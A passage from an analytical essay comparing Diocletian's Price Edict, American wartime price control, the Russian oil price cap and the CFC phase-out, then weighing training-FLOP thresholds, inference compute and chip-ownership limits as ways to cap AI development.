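The emperors made at least one exception for themselves. The first version of the price list ended with a chapter on sea freight. After masons at Aphrodisias had finished carving it, a second version of that chapter arrived, and they fitted it into the space they had left. Masons at Aezani also carved the second version. Crawford estimates that the new chapter took up about 146 lines and the old one 60, so the new one must have covered many more routes.

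On some voyages, apparently those to and from Rome, the new chapter excludes state cargoes, "which keep their own tariff". This was an important exception because the state shipped large amounts of grain and other supplies. Crawford infers that the state's rates could be higher than the maximums in the first version. The Edict's rules support his inference, since they already let people charge less than the maximum, and a lower tariff for state cargoes would have needed no exception.

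Two facts weaken the inference. Fikhman shows that in Egypt the government usually bought goods below the market price, so paying extra for freight would have been unusual. Its officials may have wanted only to stop shipowners from treating the general maximum as the proper rate for public grain. The second version also survives in fragments, with no state tariff to compare it with.

If Crawford is right, the government let shipowners charge it more than they could charge anyone else. Officials may have found the first rates too low to keep ships in service. But Crawford also suggests that the compilers may have put sea freight last because they already expected a revised version with rules for state cargoes. In that case the exception was planned and is not evidence of how the first rates worked. Bernier traces the revision to additions that Maximian's court made in the west. The western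 government therefore helped to write the law, even if it did little to enforce it.

### Prices after 301

Most of the later prices come from Egyptian papyri, which show that people did not consistently observe the maximums. Some prices from as late as 311 fall within them, but this doesn't prove obedience, because the market price may have been below the ceiling anyway. Many of the surviving figures for gold and wheat come from compulsory purchases by the state, which are little evidence of prices in ordinary trade.

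Gold gives the clearest series.

| Date | Kind of price | Denarii per Roman pound | Multiple of the Edict's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Official valuation | 60,000 | 0.8 |
| 301 | Edict's maximum | 72,000 | 1 |
| Probably 318 | Private sale | 432,000 | 6 |
| 324 | Two official purchases | 252,000 and 313,500 | 3.5 and 4.4 |

The private price of gold is about seven times the official price in the year 300, and the metal in the coins explains most of the rise. By 312 to 315 the nummus had lost more than half of its metal value because both its weight and its silver content were cut. By about 320 it weighed around 3.3 grams and was 3 percent silver, so it held about 0.1 grams of silver, a quarter of the 0.4 grams in the original 10-gram coin. The government had also doubled the coin's value in denarii in 301, so someone who priced goods by their worth in silver would have asked for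 eight times as many denarii as in 300, slightly more than the recorded rise in the price of gold.

The state was meanwhile paying well below the market. In 324 it bought gold at 27 and 42 percent below the private price from around the year 318, even though the coins had become worse since then. As late as 323 it seems to have used the Edict's prices for some purchases, such as soldiers' clothing. If cloth had risen as much as gold, a weaver paid the Edict's price got about a sixth of what the garment was worth.

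The list may have suited this use from the start. Dickey notes a rare word in the chapter on clothing, *indictionalis*, which an earlier editor took to describe garments that people owed the state as a tax in kind. The Edict's figures outlived the Edict itself, and they lasted longest where the buyer was the government, which could compel people to sell.

A minority of historians think the Edict slowed inflation for a time. The prices of 311 that fall within the maximums are consistent with this but do not prove it. Egyptian prices rose in steps anyway, so a stable period after 301 could have come without any price law. Official prices may also look stable because the law holds them down. In the worked market from the first section, a clerk who recorded legal sales under the ceiling would have written down 40 every month, while buyers who went without would have paid 80.

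### Why it failed

Debasement is the best-quantified explanation for the Edict's failure, but the measured losses of metal and the high gold prices date from 310 or later, and the law had probably lapsed by 305. This later debasement would have made the maximums unworkable by about 310 if they had still been in force. It can't explain why they lapsed earlier, unless the coins had already lost a good deal of metal before 305 or the law lasted longer than historians suppose.

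The revaluation of September 301 came early enough to affect how sellers responded to the Edict. If the Edict came first, as Crawford and Kantor believe, the emperors were not reacting to price rises caused by the revaluation, but sellers may still have refused the coins at their new value. The four nummi that a seller could legally charge for a modius of wheat contained only about 36 denarii worth of metal. That ceiling was far too low for a seller who cared about the metal, but it may have been adequate for one who expected others to accept the coins at 25 denarii each.

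The effects of bad money and low ceilings are therefore hard to tell apart. To judge whether the maximums were too low in themselves, historians would need market prices from the same places between 301 and 305, and very few survive. Fikhman argues that the officials who drew up the list collected and compared a great deal of information before setting the prices, and rejects older scholars' assumption that they knew nothing about trade. One papyrus from about 300 may be a price report made for this purpose.

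The Edict's sea freight chapter lists provinces as they were before Diocletian reorganised them, so the compilers probably took at least that part from older records. If they also took prices from old records, many ceilings would have been too low after years of rising prices, even if the list was well organised.

The single limit for all places did harm of its own, as the calculations for wheat transport showed. Prices also differed between neighbouring districts and between seasons in the official Egyptian summaries Fikhman describes, which were compiled a century or more after the Edict. Food prices varied most, especially wheat, while gold and silver varied least. The summaries can't show how large the differences were in 301, but the causes (harvests, distance and the time of year) were the same.

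A price maximum that stays the same all year discourages merchants from storing grain between harvests. Suppose that wheat sells for 80 denarii after a normal harvest and would reach 110 by the following spring. The rise of 30 pays a merchant for keeping grain through the winter and bearing the losses to damp and pests. Under a maximum of 100, he can gain only 20. After a bad harvest, the price may reach 100 at once, so he gains nothing by waiting and sells immediately. People then eat the grain early, and the town runs short in spring. The Edict's ban on withholding made this worse, since a merchant who stored grain for later could face the same charge as a hoarder.

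Lactantius's evidence suggests that the limit on transport does not fully explain the shortages he describes. Nicomedia was a port, so merchants could supply it cheaply by sea. If the shortages occurred there, something else was also discouraging sellers.

Another common explanation is that Rome had too few officials. The Ancient History Sourcebook, a collection of translated texts, remarks that modern governments with millions of employees have failed to control prices, so Rome's very small administration had no chance. This fits what little historians know of the west. Inexperience may also have mattered. Crawford points out that Greek cities had long fixed some prices, while Rome had mostly left them to buyer and seller, so officials in Gaul had probably never done this work.

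But in the same chapter Lactantius complains of too many officials, with governors and lesser officers weighing on every district and almost every city, and condemnations every day. He exaggerates, and even an enlarged administration could have been too small to monitor 1,400 prices. Still, traders in his account were afraid, which suggests at least some enforcement.

Fear could have kept goods off the market even where the maximum prices were generous. A merchant who obeyed the law might still face a false accusation, or a dispute about whether his wine was really of the second quality. If a legal sale earned him 10 denarii and carried a one in 10,000 chance of a wrongful death sentence, it would be worth the risk only if he valued his life at less than 100,000 denarii, or 4,000 days of a farm labourer's pay. A few executions in a city could make the chance seem higher than one in 10,000.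 This explanation matches the motive that Lactantius gives, but it depends on his word alone and assumes that officials carried out the bloodshed he describes.

Low ceilings, overvalued coins, the single limit and fear would each have emptied the stalls, and the surviving evidence can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that the causes differed by region. In Gaul and Britain the law seems to have failed for lack of enforcement, while in Nicomedia enforcement may have driven sellers away. More inspectors and trials might have given the law some force in Gaul, but they would have worsened the shortage in Nicomedia if fear was keeping honest traders at home.

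## Ceilings that held longer: wartime America, Russian oil and ozone-depleting gases

The Edict had several weaknesses, including unsound money, a single price list for every place and no rationing, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered most. Later governments have run caps that shared some of these weaknesses and avoided others. Three of these caps left enough data to study: American price control in the Second World War, the Western cap on the price of Russian oil, and the international phase-out of gases that damage the ozone layer.

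### The American price freeze

President Roosevelt signed the Emergency Price Control Act on 30 January 1942. The act let a new agency, the Office of Price Administration (OPA), set maximum prices and control rents, as EBSCO's *Roosevelt Signs the Emergency Price Control Act* describes. In April the OPA capped most prices at the highest each seller had charged in March.

This rule avoided the Edict's trouble with transport, because each shop's ceiling was its own March price, which already covered the cost of bringing goods to that town. But the rule was hard to check, since an inspector had to find out what the shop had charged months before. The historian Meg Jacobs, quoted by the Information Economy Project at Clemson University, writes that some shops closed and reopened with higher prices. From 1943 the OPA replaced many of the ceilings for food with local price lists in dollars and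 cents, which any shopper could compare with the price tag.

The freeze also cut the profits of sellers whose costs kept rising, partly because of the act's loopholes for farm prices. In April 1943 Roosevelt ordered officials to "hold the line" on prices and wages. The government then began to subsidise meat and butter so that processors could sell at the ceiling without a loss.

The OPA also rationed the scarcest goods. Households received books of stamps for sugar, meat, petrol and other goods, and shoppers had to hand over stamps as well as money. In the example market from the first section, buyers want 60 units at the ceiling of 40 and sellers supply 20. If the government issues 20 coupons and requires one for each unit, legal demand falls to 20 and nobody gains by queueing.

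Coupons also gave officials a second record to check. A grocer needed his customers' coupons to restock, so if he sold five of his 20 units without them, he could replace only 15. The evasion gap remained, and forgers and thieves soon supplied coupons, but an illegal seller now needed one of these coupons or an illegal source of stock, as well as a willing buyer.

At various times the OPA had 2,000 to 5,000 investigators and 500 to 1,000 attorneys, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation. In a population of about 135 million, that was one investigator for every 27,000 to 67,000 people. Many thousands of part-time volunteers helped them. Unlike the Edict, which gave customers a reason to keep quiet, the act gave them a reason to help, because anyone who had been overcharged could sue for three times the overcharge or $50, whichever was more.

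### Meat and steel

Meat was among the hardest goods to control. Packers filled sausages with soybeans, potatoes or cracker meal, according to a radio report from WAER (2022) that draws on a book by the historian Richard Lingeman. Butchers sold steaks with extra bone, and some sold horse and muskrat. In what people called the "red market", sellers charged the ceiling price of a top grade for a poor cut, a trick that the Edict had also allowed because it did not define its grades. Others ignored the ceilings and sold on the black market.

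Nobody knows how much meat went this way. Rockoff, whom FEE quotes, warns that any estimate of black-market activity has "a wide margin of potential error". He also found signs of declining quality and similar tricks in fuel oil, coal and petrol. He took this as evidence that evasion was everywhere, because sellers have little scope to disguise such uniform goods.

John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who ran the OPA's price division until 1943, wrote in *A Theory of Price Control* (1952) that "it is relatively easy to fix prices that are already fixed." He was describing industries such as steel, in which a few large firms had long set their own prices and rarely changed them. Buyers and sellers were used to a stable price and knew the customary discounts and special terms, so officials could adopt the existing price structure.

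Galbraith's other reason is that some sellers can ration scarce goods themselves. When demand exceeds supply at the ceiling price, someone has to decide which buyers go without. A steel company knows its customers and expects to deal with them for years, so it can divide the limited supply among them and has little to gain from gouging them. A cattle dealer at an auction sells to whoever is there, and if he refuses an illegal offer, the next dealer may accept it. Meat therefore needed formal rationing and far more policing than steel. By this argument, a limit on AI chips would start with an advantage, since very few companies design and make the most advanced ones.

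The ceilings also depended on trust in money. Galbraith pointed out that wartime workers earned more than they could spend at controlled prices and were willing to save the rest because they expected it to buy cars and houses after the war. Diocletian's subjects did not trust their coins to keep their value.

### What the price index missed

American price control looks like a success in the official figures. Elrod writes in *Full Employment without Inflation* that the price of the basket of goods the government tracked for low- and moderate-income families rose 12 percent under the OPA. The reference publisher EBSCO puts wartime inflation at just over 2 percent, compared with more than 16 percent in the First World War. EBSCO's figures are presumably yearly rates, and the lower one fits only the period after April 1943, since prices had risen much faster in 1942.

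Critics reply that the index recorded the wrong prices. Jacobs writes that it was not uncommon for local stores to charge "exorbitant under-the-counter prices" or to sell shoddy goods at regular prices. If official prices rose 12 percent while goods lost a tenth of their quality, buyers were paying about 24 percent more for the same value (1.12 ÷ 0.9). The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, because nobody measured the loss of quality across the economy.

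The end of controls offers a partial test. The price-control law lapsed at the end of June 1946, and Congress restored a weaker version in late July. Ranchers rushed cattle to market during the gap and held them back once ceilings on meat returned. In October, with an election three weeks away and butchers' shops empty, President Truman ended controls on meat, and most other ceilings ended in November. The government's consumer price index rose about 15 percent between June and December.

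Part of that jump was wartime inflation that the index had missed. A family that had been paying its butcher extra under the counter may have paid no more in December, but the index now recorded the full price. From March 1942 to December 1946 the index rose by about a third, or about 6 percent a year. This is a better measure of what happened to prices, because few controls were left by the end to keep increases out of the index. The rate is well above the official wartime one but still moderate for an economy at war.

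*Drastic Measures* (Rockoff 1984), a history of American price controls from colonial times to the 1970s, concludes that controls can do more good than harm in some situations. Temporary controls, for example, may reduce the unemployment and lost output that usually come with bringing inflation down. Rockoff also found evidence of widespread cheating, but a ceiling that many people evade can still hold down the average price, provided that most trade stays legal and the government drops the ceiling before it does lasting damage.

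### A cap that sellers could sail around

Unlike American grocers, who could not easily leave the OPA's jurisdiction, Russian oil exporters have been able to avoid the price cap since it began, because it applies only to oil that uses Western services. From December 2022 the G7 countries and their partners forbade their companies to ship, insure or finance Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes (2025) explain that governments feared that barring these services outright would make the world oil price spike. They wanted Russia to keep selling oil but earn less from it.

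Insurance gave the coalition its power. About a dozen mutual insurers, most of them in Western countries, cover around 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and many ports refuse ships without good cover. Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers that use no Western services.

The reward for using such a tanker depends on how far the market price is above the cap. The price of Urals, Russia's main export grade, has risen and fallen by large amounts.

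| Period | Urals, dollars a barrel | EU cap | Price above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | just under 60 | 60 | none |
| Mid-July to mid-December 2025 | about 52 on average | 47.60 for most of the period | about 4 |
| October 2026 | 91 to 92 | 44.10 | about 47 |
| November 2026 | about 64 | 44.10 | about 20 |

The prices for late 2026 come from Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026). The October gap was worth about $33 million on a cargo of 700,000 barrels, enough for an exporter to pay for an old tanker within a few voyages.

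By mid-2025 the $60 cap was too high. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* points out that when Urals crude trades below the cap, Western ships can carry it legally and the cap has no effect. In July 2025 the EU therefore cut the cap to $47.60 and adopted a formula for later changes. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission would average the price of Russian crude over 22 weeks and set the cap 15 percent below that average every six months, unless the change was 5 percent or less. The United States and Japan did not join the cut, according to OSW's *A blow to budget revenues* (2025), though Britain did.

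The first calculation lowered the cap to $44.10 from 1 February 2026, which implies an average price of about $52. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, then pushed up oil prices worldwide. By July the formula would have raised the cap to $58, as Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026) reported. EU governments instead suspended the formula for a year. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) says they did this so that Russia would not profit from the closure. The cap stays at $44.10 unless the governments review it early.

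The formula changed the cap once before governments stopped using it. It worked as designed, but its designers had not decided what the cap should do if prices rose sharply. A cap that follows the market stays close enough to the market price for some exporters to comply, but it gives Russia more money when oil is expensive. Freezing the cap legally bars Russia from earning that extra money, but makes selling oil outside the legal system far more profitable.

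### Who still obeys the oil cap

Most Russian oil now travels outside the price cap. In October 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 percent of Russia's seaborne oil, and tankers with owners or insurers in the coalition carried 37 percent, according to Wickenden's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). *Russia Chartbook* (2026), from the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, uses a slightly different classification and puts the shadow fleet's share at 67 percent overall, 78 percent for crude and 33 percent for refined products.

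With exports of 5.4 million barrels a day, those shares mean that mainstream tankers carried about 0.9 million barrels of crude a day. They could legally do so only if the seller had accepted the cap price, but Urals was selling for twice as much. A few sales may have been exempt, but much of this trade probably relied on false paperwork. FREE Policy Briefs took the same view of earlier figures, which showed 35 percent of the oil officially complying. Refined products have separate ceilings, so shipping them on mainstream tankers is less suspicious.

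The cap could still have hurt Russia if avoiding it was expensive. In early November, Urals crude sold at Russian ports for $31 to $33 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, the widest discount since April 2023. But oil for December delivery to India's west coast cost only $2.25 less than Brent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026). Most of the discount, about $29 a barrel, therefore went to shipowners, insurers and middlemen rather than to Indian refiners.

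It is uncertain how much of that cost comes from the cap. The price agency Argus blamed weak demand and high shipping costs, and fighting in the Gulf had disrupted tanker traffic. *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, a study of 25,399 cargo records, finds that the $60 cap was not binding. The gap between Brent and Urals widened most when Russia invaded Ukraine, ten months before the cap began, and later sanctions announcements had no significant effect on it. American officials had argued early on that the cap gave buyers bargaining power even when Russia sold above it, and gCaptain's *Russia sold oil far above price cap, researchers say* noted that most Russian grades did trade well below Brent. But buyers were already demanding a discount before the cap existed, which counts against the officials' argument.

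Russia's revenue is no clearer evidence that the cap worked. A European source told Agence Europe that the cap was highly effective and that Russia's revenues had fallen 30 percent in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 Russia's oil and gas tax revenue was down 17 percent on the year before, but The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes this to Ukrainian attacks on oil facilities and a stronger rouble. Wickenden found that Russia earned more from seaborne crude in October than in any other month since at least January 2022. In November its oil and gas tax revenue was nearly 45 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). An effective ceiling would have stopped Russia's earnings from rising this much with the world price.

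Lowering the cap further may not help. In a model by Cardoso and colleagues, every version of the cap hurts Russia, but when the shadow fleet can grow, a lower or more strictly enforced cap hurts it less. This can happen if Russia stops using Western ships. Less oil then reaches the market and the world price rises, so Russia earns more on each barrel carried by a shadow tanker and keeps the unsold oil in the ground for later. Cardoso and colleagues find that policies to shrink the fleet may work better.

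Governments have moved in that direction by sanctioning ships instead of policing prices. By July 2026 the EU had listed 673 vessels, barring them from its ports and from services. Schuler (2026) reports in *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* that the EU sanctioned more of the fleet's owners, managers and insurers in November. The fleet is still sailing, though. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) counted 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in October, 93 percent of them more than 15 years old.

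Some owners move from one country's flag to another. Of 41 tankers that carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea after December 2025, 20 had previously used the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 have already changed flags again. Other owners now use the Russian flag openly. Wickenden found that Russian-flagged ships delivered 47 percent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in October 2026, up from 6 percent a year earlier, while the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 112 to 40. Sanctions have made disguise less useful, but ships also need it less when they have a Russian flag, Russian insurance and a willing buyer.

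### Gases that nobody could hide for ever

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 caps quantities instead of prices. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to reduce production and consumption in steps and later brought the dates forward. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Imports count as consumption, so a country could not meet its limit by closing its factories and buying abroad.

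A few large chemical companies had made most of the world's CFCs, and they had replacements to sell. Manufacturers of new refrigerators and cars could switch to other gases at moderate cost, so they had little to gain by evading the limits.

Owners of old equipment had a much larger incentive to buy smuggled gas. In the United States of the mid-1990s, millions of cars had air conditioning that ran on CFC-12, and their owners had to either buy more gas or convert the system. Stocks were shrinking and heavily taxed, while factories in developing countries could still make the gas legally and cheaply. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes a year. They often labelled new gas as recycled, because recycled gas was still legal to trade and customs officers could hardly tell the two apart. The trade faded as people scrapped their old cars and refrigerators and demand fell.

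The most serious known breach came later and involved secret production. In 2018, scientists who measured the air reported that since about 2013 the amount of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, had fallen more slowly than it should have.

They could calculate emissions without finding the factories. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight breaks down 2 percent of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the stock falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions that year must have been 60,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, so an unexpectedly high figure doesn't prove new production by itself. But those leaks should decline over time, and emissions had risen.

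Researchers needed measurements from nearby to find the source. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, conclude that factories in eastern China made CFC-11 after the global ban. About half of the worldwide increase in emissions came from that region, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. The origin of the rest is less certain, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring station.

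China's government cracked down on the producers, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Montzka and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, also calculated the drop from air samples. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the sampling networks, describes it as comparable to the whole increase from 2012 to 2017. Park and colleagues think the 2018 warning and China's response may have prevented a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. But they date the fall in Chinese production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the warning.

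Detection was reliable but slow. The producers had about five years before anyone announced the anomaly, and much of the CFC-11 they made is still sealed in foam. Park and colleagues estimate that eastern China's store of unreleased CFC-11 was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013. That upper limit equals more than two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate, and most of the extra gas will leak out however well China now enforces the ban.

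### The four laws compared

| | Diocletian's Edict | American price control | Russian oil cap | CFC phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Vast numbers | Few in steel, very many in meat | A few large exporters outside the coalition's jurisdiction | A few chemical companies, later some hidden factories |
| Substitutes | Few for staple foods | Other foods and lower grades | Non-Western ships and insurance | Replacement gases for new equipment |
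| Rationing | None | Coupons for the scarcest goods | None | National limits that fell in steps |
| Detection | No named inspectors, and buyers risked death | Investigators, volunteers, coupons and buyers who could sue | Sales documents and ship tracking | Trade records, customs checks and air sampling |
| Adjustment | A revised chapter on sea freight | Revised ceilings and subsidies | A formula, used once and then suspended | Earlier deadlines by agreement |
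| Result | Out of force within about four years | Held for about four years, then prices jumped | Still in force, but most crude avoids it | Production almost ended, with one large breach known |

American price control lasted about as long as the Edict, so duration is a poor measure of success. Congress always meant the OPA's ceilings to be temporary, whereas a Roman governor told his province that the Edict would last forever.

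Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the five features in the table. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. The United States had sound money, rationing, volunteers and a popular war at once, so nobody can say how its ceilings would have fared without any one of these. The laws also had different aims, and only the CFC phase-out was meant to shrink a market, as a compute cap is.

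The record of evasion is also uneven. Scientists found the CFC-11 breach because they had been sampling the air for decades, but there was no comparable monitoring of illegal meat sales in wartime America. Ranking the four laws by known cheating would be a mistake, because the best-monitored law may look worse than one whose violations went undetected.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. Wartime America showed that a broad price ceiling need not empty the shops within months, at least when people trust the money and the government rations the scarcest goods. Having few sellers, which Galbraith considered an advantage, did little for the oil cap because Russia's exporters were outside the coalition's jurisdiction and could replace the coalition's services. Some manufacturers kept making CFC-11 after legal substitutes were on sale around the world, even though nearly every government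 supported the treaty system.

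## Choosing what to cap: training runs, chips, running capacity or access

One strength of the Montreal Protocol was its unit, the tonnes of a gas multiplied by the gas's power to destroy ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1, and a tonne of HCFC-22, a milder refrigerant, counts as 0.055. CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, and a manufacturer could lower its count only by making less gas or switching to a milder one.

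AI has no unit that close to the harm. A legislator can limit the FLOP in a training run, the chips a company owns, the speed at which a system runs, or access to a dangerous capability. Under any of these limits, a firm can comply and still make up the loss with something the law doesn't count, as the Roman contractors did when they diluted their red pigment.

### FLOP in a training run

A developer can calculate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips reached (utilisation). *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this method to the EU's AI Act. In one small trial, eight chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second ran for 900 seconds at 30 percent utilisation, using 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP. All the training stages of the largest model total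 about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the Act's threshold of 10^25.

Utilisation is the number most open to dispute. The developers of Thomson used rates of up to 85 percent, based on measurements from their smaller model, which made their total about 2.2 times what it would have been at 30 percent throughout. A regulator who doubts a firm's figure can assume 100 percent utilisation, which gives the most computation the chips could have done. For Thomson this is 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

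The count also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the higher of the actual operation count and its 16-bit equivalent, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it. This makes training FLOP a convenient unit for legislators, but so far they have used it mainly to impose duties. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 forbids a training run of any size. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as test results or number of business users.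 SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

US federal law currently has no such threshold. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would use the same figure to decide which systems come under federal oversight.

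Other proposals would stop large runs altogether. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants hard limits on both training and running AI, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit. Besides their ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any existing model. They include the lower limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models that nobody can recall, but governments could still prevent large improvements to them.

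In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

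| Rule or proposal | Line in training FLOP | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to report incidents and publish safety plans | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the US government | Revoked |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | A pause until a new department sets rules | Introduced in September 2026 |
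| Aguirre | 10^27 | Training forbidden | Example in an essay |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for existing models | Training forbidden | Draft treaty |

Aguirre's limit on training is a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Both want to prevent superintelligence, so the difference shows how imprecisely anyone can link FLOP to danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they chose a low limit for that reason.

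### More capability from the same training run

Existing thresholds leave out inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the AI Act, the revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice attach no obligation to it. Ansari also lists four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an already trained model, or spend more compute on inference. A law can deal with the first three by adding the earlier training to the new total. Extra inference requires no further training, so no way of adding up training runs will catch it.

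The simplest way to use extra inference is to let a model try a problem many times. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 460 give a 99 percent chance. Repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve the problem and someone can recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but hard for a business plan.

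Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. Suppose the first model uses 10^15 FLOP per answer and the second needs 10^17 to match it. The second model saves 99 × 10^24 FLOP in training and uses an extra 99 × 10^15 on each answer, so its total compute is lower until it has given a billion answers.

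The figures for compute per answer are invented, but they show which firms would find the switch attractive. A company with hundreds of millions of customers might pass a billion answers within days, so a limit on training would burden it heavily. The limit would barely affect a group that needed ten thousand answers to design a weapon or improve its own AI. One H100 running at half its rated speed would produce each answer in under two minutes. A training cap may therefore restrain the mass market much more than it restrains a small project with a dangerous aim.

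Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the small model keeps much of the large one's performance, so the size of its own training run is a poor guide to what it can do. It may also be small enough to run on private machines that no cloud company oversees.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts the compute used to train a larger model toward the training compute of any smaller model distilled from its data. If the larger model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one 10^24, the smaller one counts as 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

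This prevents a developer from restarting the count at zero, but it is hard to apply when the answers came from another company, which may keep the size of its runs secret. It would also give a modest translation tool that learned from a few thousand of the large model's answers almost the same total as a close copy of that model. The AI Act's recitals mention only the compute used to produce artificial training data, which is usually a small fraction of the compute used to train the model that produced the data.

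Experiments raise a similar problem. Aguirre's definitions leave out trial models that people judged and threw away, so a company could use most of its compute on trials and count only the final run, even though it may have learned from the trials how to make that run succeed. Scher and colleagues' broader definition of training includes large searches in which a developer trains many versions of a model to compare settings.

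### Chips owned

A limit on chip ownership covers training and inference together, so a company can't escape it by moving work from one to the other. It also limits what an owner could do in future, so a country or company that suddenly broke its promises and began a forbidden run would have too few chips to finish quickly. But it restricts harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

If the law only counted chips, companies would buy the fastest ones. Counting in H100-equivalents reduces this problem by measuring speed. Scher and colleagues also take memory and networking into account. In their draft, chips form a "covered cluster" if their combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count together if they are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on the same job.

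The draft does not limit the total number of chips in the world. Governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility and register it, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep smaller sets of chips outside the system. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so registering larger clusters helps enforce the limit on training.

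A company can get around a limit on chip ownership by renting chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that cloud companies often let customers use hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Such a rental costs up to tens of millions of dollars and is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a limit that counted only owned chips would miss two of the leading developers. A legislator would have to count rented chips toward the customer's limit too.

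Chips in different places can also share a job. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, requires less frequent updates between devices. A rule that identifies a cluster by its fast connections therefore becomes weaker as developers use more reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues cover this case by referring to chips working on the same job, but an inspector can measure a cable's speed more easily than find out whether chips in two distant buildings are sharing a job.

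### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the export rules

American export controls provide the best-documented case of a company designing products to fit a legal limit on compute. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of its numbers in bits.

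Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 for China by cutting the H100's connection speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Nvidia could legally sell both the A800 and the H800 without a licence.

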